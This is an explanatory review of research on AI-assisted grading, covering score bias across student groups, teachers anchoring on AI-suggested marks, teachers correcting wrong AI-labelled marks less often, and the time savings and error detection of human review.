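Finding the pattern takes many essays. Suppose the difference between AI and human marks has a standard deviation of about one point across essays. Researchers would then need about 190 blind-marked essays from each of two groups to estimate the gap between them with a margin of error of 0.2 points. One teacher's classes would rarely provide that many, but a school district or a software company could collect them.

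Even when totals show a difference between groups, the cause may be unclear. The Hechinger Report, an American education news organisation, reported that GPT-4o awarded only three 6s, the top mark, while the human raters awarded 732. Asian American students had written the strongest essays on average. An AI that avoids top marks will take the most points from whichever group earns the most of them, even if it treats equally good essays alike. The ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, could not explain the extra penalty for Asian American students. Marked examples might have made GPT-4o's scores fairer, but the researchers had not given it any.

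One way to separate these explanations is to compare essays that human raters judged about equally good. Gayed (2026) did this in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, using 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 different first languages. Gayed trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 model on 480 other TOEFL essays and compared its scores with human ratings of low, medium or high.

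The model chose the same band as the human raters for 78 percent of the essays, and nearly all the rest were one band off. It confused low with high on only two or three essays, so a reviewer looking for glaring mistakes would have found almost none. But within every band, the model consistently scored writers with European first languages higher than writers with East Asian ones.

Some of that difference may reflect essay quality. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data do not include the exact human scores. The human raters placed 61 percent of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17 percent of Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays may have been closer to the top of the band. Blind marks on the full scale would show how much of the gap remains between essays of equal quality.

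Other tests have found little bias. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight language models and found that nearly all made similar errors for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for younger and older ones. Differences reached 5 percent on commentaries and suggestions. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested the scoring of French essays and found no gender bias. It found small differences by language and task only among essays on which the human raters had agreed weakly. Another model could still be biased, as could scoring on another kind of assignment, so a school needs evidence about the tool it uses.

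The school should also compare the marks of different groups of students before and after review. If the AI's marks are 0.2 points further below the blind marks for one group than for another, and the approved grades show the same gap, the teachers have not reduced the bias. They could also widen it, since classroom teachers usually know whose essay they are reading. Exam boards avoid this problem by hiding candidates' names and schools from examiners.

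Comments can differ between groups even when the marks do not. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen at Stanford University asked four language models, including GPT-4o but none of the newest, to comment on 600 eighth-grade essays. They submitted the essays first without any information about the writers, and later with randomly assigned descriptions of them. One AI tutor suggested addressing counterarguments when the writer was described as high-achieving, but commented only on spelling and an unclear sentence when the writer of the same text was described as struggling. Tan and Phalen could see the difference because they had both versions, but a teacher would see only one, and either could pass for sensible advice.

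## Does seeing a suggested mark pull the teacher's own mark towards it?

Seeing a proposed mark may change the mark a teacher gives, even if she reads every essay carefully. Exam boards faced this problem long before AI could grade essays, because they often ask one examiner to check another's marking. In their studies, examiners who could see an earlier mark usually gave marks much closer to it. It is harder to establish whether this made their marks worse.

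### How to measure the pull

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 14 out of 20, but she sees a proposed 10 and gives it 12. Her mark has moved by 2, and the proposal was 4 away from her own view, so the pull is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. In general:

pull = (mark without suggestion − mark with suggestion) ÷ (mark without suggestion − suggestion)

A pull of 0 means that the suggestion made no difference, and a pull of 1 means that she adopted it.

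Measuring this effect is difficult because researchers need to know what mark the teacher would have given without the suggestion. They can ask her to commit to a mark before they reveal the suggested one, or they can ask other teachers to mark the same essay without a suggestion. If 100 teachers see a proposed 10 and give 12 on average, they may have been pulled down from 14, or they may already have thought the essay deserved 12. Showing some teachers a 10 and others a 16 would reveal whether the suggested mark affects theirs, but measuring how far each suggestion moved them also requires a group that sees no suggestion.

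*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes a randomised trial that found no evidence of anchoring. Reviewers scored a research paper presented in a weaker form, then revised their scores after seeing it in a stronger one. Anchoring should have made their revised scores lower than those of a control group that saw only the stronger form, but the two sets of scores were almost the same. However, the anchor was the reviewer's own earlier score, and a score from someone else may have a different effect.

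The measure is unreliable for a single teacher. If she would have given 14 but gives 13 after seeing a suggestion of 13, that counts as a pull of 1, although she might have changed her mark by that much on any second reading. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* (Weber and Röseler, 2025) describes anchoring as a very robust effect, but suggests that most experiments measure an individual's susceptibility to it unreliably. A school could therefore estimate the average pull across its staff more reliably than it could rank individual teachers by how strongly they are pulled.

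### When the earlier mark came from a person

In an experiment published in 2009, Dünnebier, Gräsel and Krolak-Schwerdt varied what teachers learned about a student's performance before assessing it, and the teachers' assessments moved towards that information. Tobisch and Dresel (2016) describe the experiment in *Herkunftsbezogene Disparitäten bei Lehrkrafturteilen*, a German study of bias in teachers' judgements, but do not give the size of the effect. Studies of second marking give a better idea of how strong the pull can be.

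In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked 200 exam scripts. Murphy had removed the first examiner's marks and comments from half of them. He found that this made a "considerable difference" to how closely the marks agreed. But the two halves contained different scripts, so one may have been easier to agree on.

Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, avoided that problem. She took 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from the GCSE, the exam that most pupils in England take at 16. Two senior or experienced examiners in each subject re-marked the scripts. For each script, one examiner could see the original marks and comments and the other could not.

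In English, marked out of 40, examiners' blind marks differed from the original marks by 5.64 on average, compared with 1.84 when they could see the originals. In Greek, marked out of 60, the average difference fell from 1.97 to 0.67. Seeing the original marks and comments therefore reduced the difference by about two thirds in both subjects, a pull of roughly 0.67. Examiners gave exactly the original mark to 3 percent of the English scripts when marking blind and to 36 percent when they could see it.

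The effect doesn't show in the Greek averages. The examiners' average mark was 43.9 when they marked blind and 44.1 when they saw the original marks, because the upward and downward shifts cancelled out. The effect shows in the English averages because the examiners were more generous than the original markers. They gave an average of 25.3 when marking blind and 22.7 when they could see the original marks, which averaged 22.1. A test of AI suggestions that compared only class averages could also miss a strong pull towards the suggested marks.

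These examiners still read the scripts when the original marks were visible. They marked five or six an hour with or without those marks, although some had expected the marked scripts to be quicker. A normal marking time therefore doesn't show that a reviewer has reached her own view.

When the senior examiners could see the original marks, fewer scripts also went to the principal examiner, who had to settle any case where two marks for a script differed by more than a tenth of the available marks. This happened with 103 of the 200 English scripts when the senior examiners marked blind, but with only 23 when they saw the original marks. A school that asks for a second opinion only when the teacher and the AI disagree would likewise ask for fewer if the teacher saw the AI's mark first.

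AQA, an English exam board, found a similar pattern when senior examiners checked whether other examiners were ready to mark. The examiners' marks differed more from the agreed marks on photocopied scripts than from the senior examiners' marks on live scripts, where the senior examiners could see the marks they were checking. AQA suggested that those marks had influenced the senior examiners, which would have made the examiners under review look more accurate than they were.

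Vidal Rodeiro suggests that her results may have arisen because the second examiners could not ignore the earlier judgement, or because the comments pointed them to features of the answer that they would otherwise have missed. She also cites earlier work suggesting that if the first examiner overlooks something important, the second is more likely to overlook it too. An AI's comments could have this effect even when the tool shows no mark. The University of Zurich warns that software that sorts answers into groups could also act as an anchor, because examiners might award more points to an answer if its group has a keyword they are looking for.

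One way to choose between these interpretations is to check whether examiners become more accurate when they see a colleague's marks. In *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, Fearnley (2005) had examiners in each of two subjects, English and Business Studies, mark the same 100 scripts, either blind or in pairs in which the second examiner saw the first one's marks and comments. Fearnley compared their marks with those of a senior examiner who had marked independently. A smaller gap in the table means closer agreement with the senior examiner. Fearnley selected the pairs shown there using the examiners' past performance.

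| Subject and maximum mark | Could examiners see a partner's marks? | One examiner's gap from the senior examiner | Gap for the average of a pair | Reported gain from a second mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 54 | Second examiner could | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| English, 54 | No | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Business Studies, 55 | Second examiner could | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Business Studies, 55 | No | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

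Averaging two marks helps because the examiners' mistakes partly cancel out. If the second examiner has moved towards the first, they share more mistakes and averaging helps less. This could explain the smaller gains in the visible condition, but so could useful learning, because a second examiner who had already learned from her partner's good judgement would gain less from averaging. But then the examiners who saw a partner's marks should have been closer to the senior examiner's marks than those who marked alone. In English they were hardly any closer, and in Business Studies they were further away.

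This is only modest evidence of bias. Different examiners marked in the two conditions. The Business Studies examiners in the visible condition were more generous overall, which could explain their larger gaps. In English, the two gains differ by only a fifth of a mark.

### When the suggestion comes from an AI

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, recorded teachers' marks before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. Ten trainee teachers with no grading experience and five experienced teachers marked 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They were then shown a score, a confidence level and an explanation from software the researchers had built on Meta's Llama 3 model, and could revise their marks.

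Xiao and colleagues compared the marks with scores that experienced teachers had given the essays earlier. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. The trainees' agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.66 after they saw the AI's suggestions. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but there were only five of them, so the increase could have been chance. The software alone scored 0.73.

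The trainees would therefore have agreed better with the reference scores if they had copied the AI's marks. On these essays, at least, the AI's marks pulled theirs too little. The experienced teachers did better with the AI than they or the software did alone, which is what schools want from review.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the suggestions, though. Nobody reread the essays without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading. Xiao and colleagues had also trained the software on other essays from the same collection, with scores from the same exams, so teachers who moved towards its score were moving towards the standard the researchers used to judge their marks. The experienced teachers' marks also became less spread out, but people who see the same number tend to agree more whether or not it is right.

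Xiao and colleagues did not report separately what happened when the AI was wrong, and they left for later research the question of whether unreliable suggestions mislead markers. Their closest evidence comes from essays on which the software had low confidence, where its agreement with the reference scores fell to 0.55, compared with 0.68 for the experienced teachers and 0.57 for the trainees. Teachers have good reason to give the suggestion less weight on such essays, and the experienced teachers rated the confidence level the most helpful part of the display.

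The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* covers an experiment in which all 1,300 teachers saw a deliberately wrong mark. The experiment can therefore compare how teachers responded to marks with different labels, but it cannot measure how much seeing a mark pulls a teacher's own mark towards it.

A publicly registered trial includes the missing comparison group. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 schoolteachers for a nine-minute online survey in which they grade short, realistic examples of student work. One group sees no AI suggestion, another sees a suggested grade, and a third sees the same grade with some context about the task and a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggestions are deliberately wrong.

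The group without AI shows what marks teachers give unaided. The researchers can then measure how far right and wrong suggestions each shift teachers' marks, and whether giving a reason helps teachers reject a bad grade or makes it more convincing. The registration does not say clearly whether each teacher stays in one group or switches between examples. Switching could blur the comparison, because a teacher who has just seen several low suggestions may mark the next piece more harshly even without a suggestion. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry lists no results.

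Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a larger trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*. It was due to finish in July 2026, and its registration also lists no results. Each of 3,000 teachers was to mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a trained assistant that the researchers had designed to be either fair or harsh. If teachers with the harsh assistant give lower marks than those working alone, the advice has lowered their marks. But some teachers may never ask the assistant about the mark, so the trial will measure the effect of having access to advice, which may be weaker than the effect of seeing a suggested mark already on the screen.

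### When moving towards the suggestion is sensible

A teacher who moves from 14 to 12 after seeing a 10 has not necessarily made a mistake. Her own mark is uncertain too, and an accurate second opinion is a reason to revise it. How far she should move depends on how accurate each of them usually is. Let *T* be the typical size of the teacher's error and *A* the typical size of the AI's. If neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are unrelated, the best pull is:

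T² ÷ (T² + A²)

If the teacher and the AI are both typically off by 2 marks, the best pull is 0.5, which gives her mark of 12 and reduces her typical error from 2 marks to about 1.4. If the AI is typically off by only 1 mark and she is still off by 2, the best pull is 0.8, which gives 10.8. If the AI is off by 2 and she is off by 1, the best pull is 0.2, which gives 13.2. A pull of 0.67, like the one in Vidal Rodeiro's study, could therefore be too strong or too weak, depending on who made the suggestion.

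The formula assumes that the teacher has a view of her own to combine with the AI's. If she would have given the essay 14 unaided but sees the AI's 10 before she starts reading, she may look harder for faults and decide the essay is worth 12. If she then splits the difference between 12 and 10, she gives it 11. She believes that she has given the AI's mark half the weight, but it has moved her own mark three quarters of the way from 14 to 10.

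The assumption that the teacher's and the AI's errors are unrelated is also a strong one. If fluent prose tends to impress both of them, they will overrate the same essays, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that the marks are right than it seems. If the AI's marks are consistently too high or too low, they need correcting before she gives them any weight. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI's marks for handwritten exams had a correlation of 0.97 with a human marker's but were 0.68 marks higher on average. A teacher who moved halfway towards marks like these would raise her own by about a third of a mark on average.

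How far a teacher moves towards the AI's mark should also depend on the essay. If teachers move 70 percent of the way towards right suggestions but only 20 percent towards wrong ones, they are using what they read to decide when to trust the AI. If they move 50 percent of the way in both cases, they are giving the suggestion the same weight whatever the essay contains. That may still make their marks more accurate on average if the AI is accurate enough, but it does little for a student whose suggested mark is badly wrong. If the AI proposes 10 for an essay worth 14 because it missed a page, and the teacher settles on 12, the student still gets two marks too few, even though the software will log the change as a correction.

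## Do teachers correct a wrong mark less often when it comes from AI?

How much a suggested mark influences teachers may depend on who they think gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, using deliberately wrong marks. When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' own marks were further from the correct one if the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI. When it was too high, the label made no clear difference.

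### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited practising teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher saw one exercise in her own subject, such as mathematics, science or Ancient Greek, with a student's five answers and a list showing whether each was correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved.

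The mark of 5 was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one version and one label. The marks shown to teachers did not come from an AI system, but the researchers had asked ChatGPT-4o to grade the exercises and judged that it made similar mistakes.

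The main outcome was the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in either version. In the harsh version, a teacher who gave 7 and one who overshot and gave 9 both had a gap of 1.

### Harsh and lenient mistakes

| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
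|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The adjusted differences account for each teacher's subject, county and characteristics such as age, experience and usual leniency. If the label had no effect on harsh marks, a difference as large as 0.300 points would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22 percent larger under the AI label, which is 0.300 divided by 1.384. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.200 points, or 14 percent. Both comparisons are fair because the computer assigned the labels at random, but the size of the effect depends noticeably on the adjustment.

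Both figures are small compared with the three-point error. If nobody overshot the fair mark, teachers raised the mark for work worth 8 from 5 to an average of about 6.6 under the colleague label and 6.4 under the AI label. They removed 54 percent of the error in the first case and 47 percent in the second, even though the list of right and wrong answers was on the screen. The label accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the error that remained under the AI label, so teachers would have left most of it even if they had believed the 5 came from a colleague.

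These averages do not show how many teachers approved the 5. A gap of 1.38 could mean that 46 percent approved it and everyone else gave 8, or that nearly everyone gave a 6 or a 7. In the first case, a label effect of 0.3 points would mean that one more teacher in ten approved the wrong mark. In the second, the same effect would mean that just as many teachers corrected the mark, but by slightly less. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the AI label as making correction less likely, which is one possible reading of the averages.

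The interval for the lenient result runs from −0.627 to 0.412. That range includes 0.300, so the label could have had as large an effect on lenient marks as on harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together and report that the label effect differed significantly between them. However, a rough calculation from their separate estimates, treating them as independent, gives a difference of 0.41 points with a margin of error of 0.56, which does not rule out zero. The combined analysis may be more precise because it can allow for similarities between teachers in the same county. Still, the evidence that the label matters for harsh marks is stronger than the evidence that it matters *more* for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

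Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the experiment before it began, under the title *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. They proposed to recruit 600 teachers and compare how closely they followed a human's mark and an AI's. The public part of the registration does not mention harsh and lenient versions or the fairness gap, though the private part may. Averaged over both versions, the published estimates give a label effect of only about 0.1 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The harsh result remains statistically significant after a simple correction for testing two versions, which doubles its p-value from 0.003 to 0.006.

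In an opinion piece for the Greek newspaper To Vima, one of the researchers states the finding without limiting it to harsh marks. That omission matters because teachers left larger gaps in the lenient version than in the harsh one, whichever label they saw.

Teachers' leniency may explain why those gaps were larger. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that a teacher inclined to add a point or two would move towards the fair mark in the harsh version and away from it in the lenient one. Leniency would not explain the label effect on harsh marks, because both label groups saw the same work.

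### Which teachers were most affected

In the harsh version, Goulas and colleagues found a significant label effect in four groups: 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not distinguishable from zero among older teachers, teachers with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those with lower technological literacy. No group showed a significant effect in the lenient version.

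A significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the two groups differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups because some of the intervals, including those for age, overlap. The four results are not independent either, since a 40-year-old literature teacher who has a master's degree and rates her computer skills highly would count in all of them. Humanities and mathematics teachers also saw different exercises, which may explain the difference between them.

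The group names can also mislead. The "younger" group included teachers up to age 50. The median self-rating for technological literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so a teacher in the lower group could still have considered herself good with technology.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* leaves out the caution and describes younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Its headline also overstates the results, because the teachers rated the AI less favourably than a colleague.

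### Distrust of AI grading

At the end of the survey, teachers rated AI grading on the same scale from −5 to 5. On average, they rated its ability to be fair at 0.03, their willingness to use it at −1.03, and its ethical acceptability at −1.33. They were more open to AI for other work, and 48 percent used it at least weekly to prepare lessons.

About three quarters of the teachers' comments expressing reservations concerned moral or ethical problems, mainly AI's inability to consider a student's circumstances, and the rest concerned technical limits. One teacher asked whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or of lessons missed because a teacher was absent. A teacher could therefore think AI unfit to grade students but still trust it to add up five answers, in which case her objections would give her little reason to doubt the 5.

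Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The experiment supports only the narrower claim that teachers as a group doubted AI grading and corrected the harsh AI mark less fully than the colleague's. It does not show that the most distrustful teachers corrected the AI mark least. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3 points on each question, so many teachers viewed AI grading favourably, and they may have been the ones who deferred to it.

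*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online lesson on working with AI, notes that Goulas and colleagues did not test whether sceptical teachers resisted the mark more. Teachers also gave their opinions after seeing the exercise, when half of them had just seen an algorithm make an obvious mistake, which may have lowered the averages.

Some evidence suggests that individual distrust helps reviewers correct errors. In the lenient version, teachers with a lower opinion of the grader, whether colleague or AI, tended to give fairer marks. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, attitudes to AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic characteristic, and sceptics caught more of them. That experiment had no group that believed the suggestions came from a person, so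 it cannot show whether sceptics would have checked a colleague just as closely.

Other research also finds that people can dislike AI's work without using it less. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each revised a mathematics learning goal after receiving written feedback on it from an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model. The trainees had to guess which of the three had written the feedback. They recognised the language model's feedback only 36 percent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. They rated the language model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it, but their guess was not significantly associated with how much of it they used. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so trainees may have assumed that a person wrote the feedback because they liked it.

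Outside an experiment, teachers who distrust AI grading may choose not to use it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) found that teachers were more divided over using AI for grading than for any lesson-preparation task, and that three of the teachers studied excluded AI from grading altogether. Some refused to let it mark quizzes, even though an answer key would have made its marks easy to check, because they thought students expected marking to show the teacher's own effort. If many sceptics opt out, the teachers who review AI-proposed grades in schools will trust AI more than the average teacher in the Greek survey does.

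Teachers who do use AI grading may see themselves as firmly in charge. An engineering teacher in the Washington State pilot told Tian and colleagues that the tool was like a new teaching assistant, and that the teacher still reviewed the work and made the final decision. The Greek teachers also made the final decision, but when a mark was labelled as coming from AI, they corrected less than half of a visible error on average.

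### Does harshness make an AI look competent?

Megalokonomou's explanation, given to Monash Business School, is that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Her article links this to Amabile's 1983 paper *Brilliant but cruel*, on how people perceive negative evaluators. To test the idea, the survey had teachers rate the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they themselves understood the reasoning behind the mark.

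Goulas and colleagues then carried out a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step. The proposed chain is that the AI label changes how able the grader seems, and that this changes how much of the error the teacher corrects. The estimate multiplies the two steps:

effect through ability = (change in perceived ability caused by the AI label) × (change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability)

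For harsh marks, the product was 0.218 points. Dividing this by the total label effect of 0.300 gives the article's figure of 73 percent. The same calculation for responsibility gives 0.143 points, or 47 percent. The two shares add up to 120 percent because the researchers estimated them separately, and a teacher who considers a grader able will often consider it responsible too. The shares may also be slightly too high, because in each analysis the effect through the rating and the remaining effect add up to about 0.34 points, not 0.300. Dividing by 0.34 lowers the shares to about 64 and 42 percent.

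A more serious problem is that the article reports conflicting results for the first step, the link between the AI label and perceived ability. It says that in the harsh version the AI label went with higher perceived ability, which in turn went with a larger gap. But it also reports that teachers rated the colleague's ability above the AI's in both versions. If, for example, the AI label lowered perceived ability by one point, and each point of ability widened the gap by 0.1, the effect through ability would be −0.1, so the label would have made teachers' marks fairer.

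The published effect is positive, so if the label lowered perceived ability, the second step must also be negative. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able left smaller gaps, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could have reversed the first step, but the article reports no such reversal. The 73 percent figure is therefore not good evidence that teachers deferred because they thought the AI was competent.

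Goulas and colleagues observe that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, but that the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They interpret this as evidence that harshness signals competence. Their other results suggest that the gap narrowed because teachers rated a human colleague less favourably for a harsh mark than for a lenient one, while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same.

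This leaves two explanations for the label effect. Teachers may have deferred to the AI, or they may have been especially ready to overrule a colleague who had been unfair to a student. A third group who saw the 5 without a named source could have shown which explanation was right. If those teachers had corrected the harsh mark as fully as the colleague group did, the AI label must have reduced correction, whereas if they had corrected it only as far as the AI group did, the colleague label must have increased it.

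Another weakness is that teachers rated the grader after entering their own mark. This order kept the rating questions from influencing the mark, but, as Silicon Canals observes, teachers who had left the wrong mark in place may have rated the grader favourably to justify their decision. The researchers call their findings about the explanation suggestive. They propose experiments that vary the grader's record of accuracy, to test whether making an AI look more able changes how much teachers correct it.

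### From one exercise to real grading

Teachers saw a list of right and wrong answers, so the experiment tested whether they would overrule a visible mistake. When reviewing an essay, they would have to find the mistake first. Goulas and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task so that differences between the groups would reflect the label and not the difficulty of the work. They expect that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could either increase reliance on AI or lead teachers to rely more on their own judgement. The mark had no consequences for a real student, and half the teachers finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes or less. Some may have taken less care than they would with their own class, though this would have applied under both labels.

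It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap the suggested mark caused, because the experiment had no group without a suggestion. Silicon Canals nevertheless concludes that teachers anchored heavily on the 5. Teachers who gave partial credit for a wrong answer, or weighted some answers more than others, might not have chosen exactly 8 or 2 even without a suggestion. The researchers found a similar label effect when they moved the fair mark by a point, so the comparison between labels does not depend on the exact fair mark.

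The respondents were also older and more likely to have a doctorate than Greek schoolteachers as a whole. Their average age was 49, compared with 40, and 8 percent had a doctorate, compared with about 2 percent.

In experiments outside teaching, people have given AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment also responded too little to AI predictions, although they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

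These results are compatible with the Greek ones, because radiologists and fact-checkers who give AI too little weight overall could still follow it too far when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer who always moves 40 percent of the way towards the AI's answer moves too little when the AI is more accurate than she is, and too far when it is wrong. The AI mark in the Greek experiment was always wrong, so any movement towards it was a mistake. Giving AI too little weight is also different from a label effect, because the same people might give a colleague's advice even less weight.

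Researchers did vary the label in an experiment with physicians, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, attributing diagnostic advice to either an AI or a human radiologist. The physicians rated the advice more highly when it was attributed to the AI, whereas the Greek teachers rated the AI below a colleague. All the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether physicians would have caught fewer mistakes when the advice was labelled as AI.

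The follow-up trials by members of the Greek team will not repeat the comparison between AI and colleague labels. The trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in 2025 adds a group that sees no suggestion, which the first experiment lacked, but it has no group that sees a colleague's suggestion. *Teacher Biases and AI* also has no colleague group. It randomly assigns student names to identical scripts to test whether AI advice widens or narrows differences in how teachers mark them.

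## What happens to review when time is short and errors are rare?

Each teacher in the Greek experiment checked one exercise, and the mark on it was always wrong. At school, a teacher may have 150 essays to check, and most of the proposed marks may be right. Time pressure and rare errors probably both lead people to miss a larger share of the errors, though most of the evidence comes from people searching images rather than marking essays.

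### A time budget for 150 essays

Suppose a teacher has five classes of 30 students, and each student hands in an 800-word essay. Marking all 150 essays without AI takes her 25 hours, at ten minutes each. Reading each essay once at 250 words a minute takes 3.2 minutes, or 8 hours in total. If AI did everything else, she would save 17 hours, or 68 percent. If she saves more than that, she either didn't read every essay in full or read faster than 250 words a minute.

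She would save 68 percent of her grading time only if she approved each mark as soon as she finished reading the essay. If she took two more minutes per essay to compare the score with the rubric and tidy the comment, she would spend 13 hours in total and save 48 percent. To save 80 percent, she would have to finish each essay in two minutes, which would leave time only to read it at 400 words a minute.

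Researchers have measured much smaller savings. In the Michigan trial, assistants' grading times did not fall, and in the machine-learning course, assistants who saw AI drafts spent slightly longer on each answer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint on how to measure the time AI saves, gives an example from outside education. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts, a rate at which the teacher would finish her 150 essays in 15 minutes. The GDPval paper put the speed-up for GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times, a time saving of 11 to 28 percent, once an expert had to review the output and redo whatever failed.

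Teachers may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *The Myth of AI Time Savings*, the blogger fitzyhistory describes a teacher who spends 20 minutes making an elaborate worksheet with AI and reports saving 40, because it would have taken her an hour alone. But she would never have made it without AI, so she has spent 20 extra minutes. A teacher who sends longer comments because AI drafts them could make the same mistake.

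Lijo argues that nobody should report time saved without also reporting the errors that got through. He imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time but leaves the wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

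### Checking every answer in Brussels

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) measured both time and agreement in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students took six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. Together the tests could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked an anonymous image of each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed grading key.

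The highest of the five scores became the proposed grade, because the researchers thought a mark that was too low was worse for a student than one that was too high. A human grader then reviewed every answer alongside all five scores and the model's reasoning, and accepted or overruled the proposal. Teaching assistants also marked a random sample without seeing the AI's scores.

For the timing test, six experienced graders each marked 30 answers to each of two questions, both with and without AI. On each question, one grader started with AI and another without it, so practice would not favour either method. The results show an average time saving of 23.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 40.5 percent. The paper's abstract also gives about 23 percent, but its introduction gives 16.

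Averaging the graders' individual savings on a logarithmic scale reproduces the 23 percent from the raw times. Total grading time fell slightly less, by 20 percent, from 3 hours 14 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes. Neither calculation gives 16 percent. Graders spent about 26 seconds on each answer, down from 32, so they still spent most of their usual time on each one.

The average doesn't show how much the saving changed between the two questions that each grader marked. The raw times, which appear to be listed in the order of marking, give a saving of about 6 percent on the first question and 37 percent on the second. The graders may have learned to use the tool, the later questions may have suited it better, or the graders may have begun to check less closely. The times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

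These times leave out some of the work on both sides. The researchers had to revise the grading keys repeatedly because GPT-5.1 followed them so literally, and staff had to check the student numbers that the scanner had read. But the graders who worked without AI did so on screen with the answers already in order, which is faster than handling paper.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared marks using quadratic weighted kappa, as Xiao and colleagues did. When two graders worked without AI, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the six questions. When graders could see the AI's proposals, their agreement with the proposed score ranged from 0.43 to 0.94. In six of the 12 comparisons, a grader agreed more closely with the proposal than the two graders had agreed with each other. The lowest figure, 0.43, came from a question on which both graders expected a step that was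 not in the grading key.

The marks that graders gave without AI are better evidence of how well GPT-5.1 graded, because its marks could not have influenced the graders. Their marks typically differed from GPT-5.1's by one point out of ten, the same as the typical difference between two graders. When graders could see the AI's marks, the typical difference shrank but the average difference barely changed, because they still disagreed widely with the AI in about 3 percent of cases. The researchers think anchoring may explain this pattern.

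The paper also concludes that human checking limits the effect of the model's occasional errors. But the wide disagreements are cases in which a grader noticed something wrong, and a wrong mark that she approved would count as agreement. The paper does not report how many proposals graders overruled, or whether the blind markers found errors that reviewers had missed, so the detection rate could be high or low.

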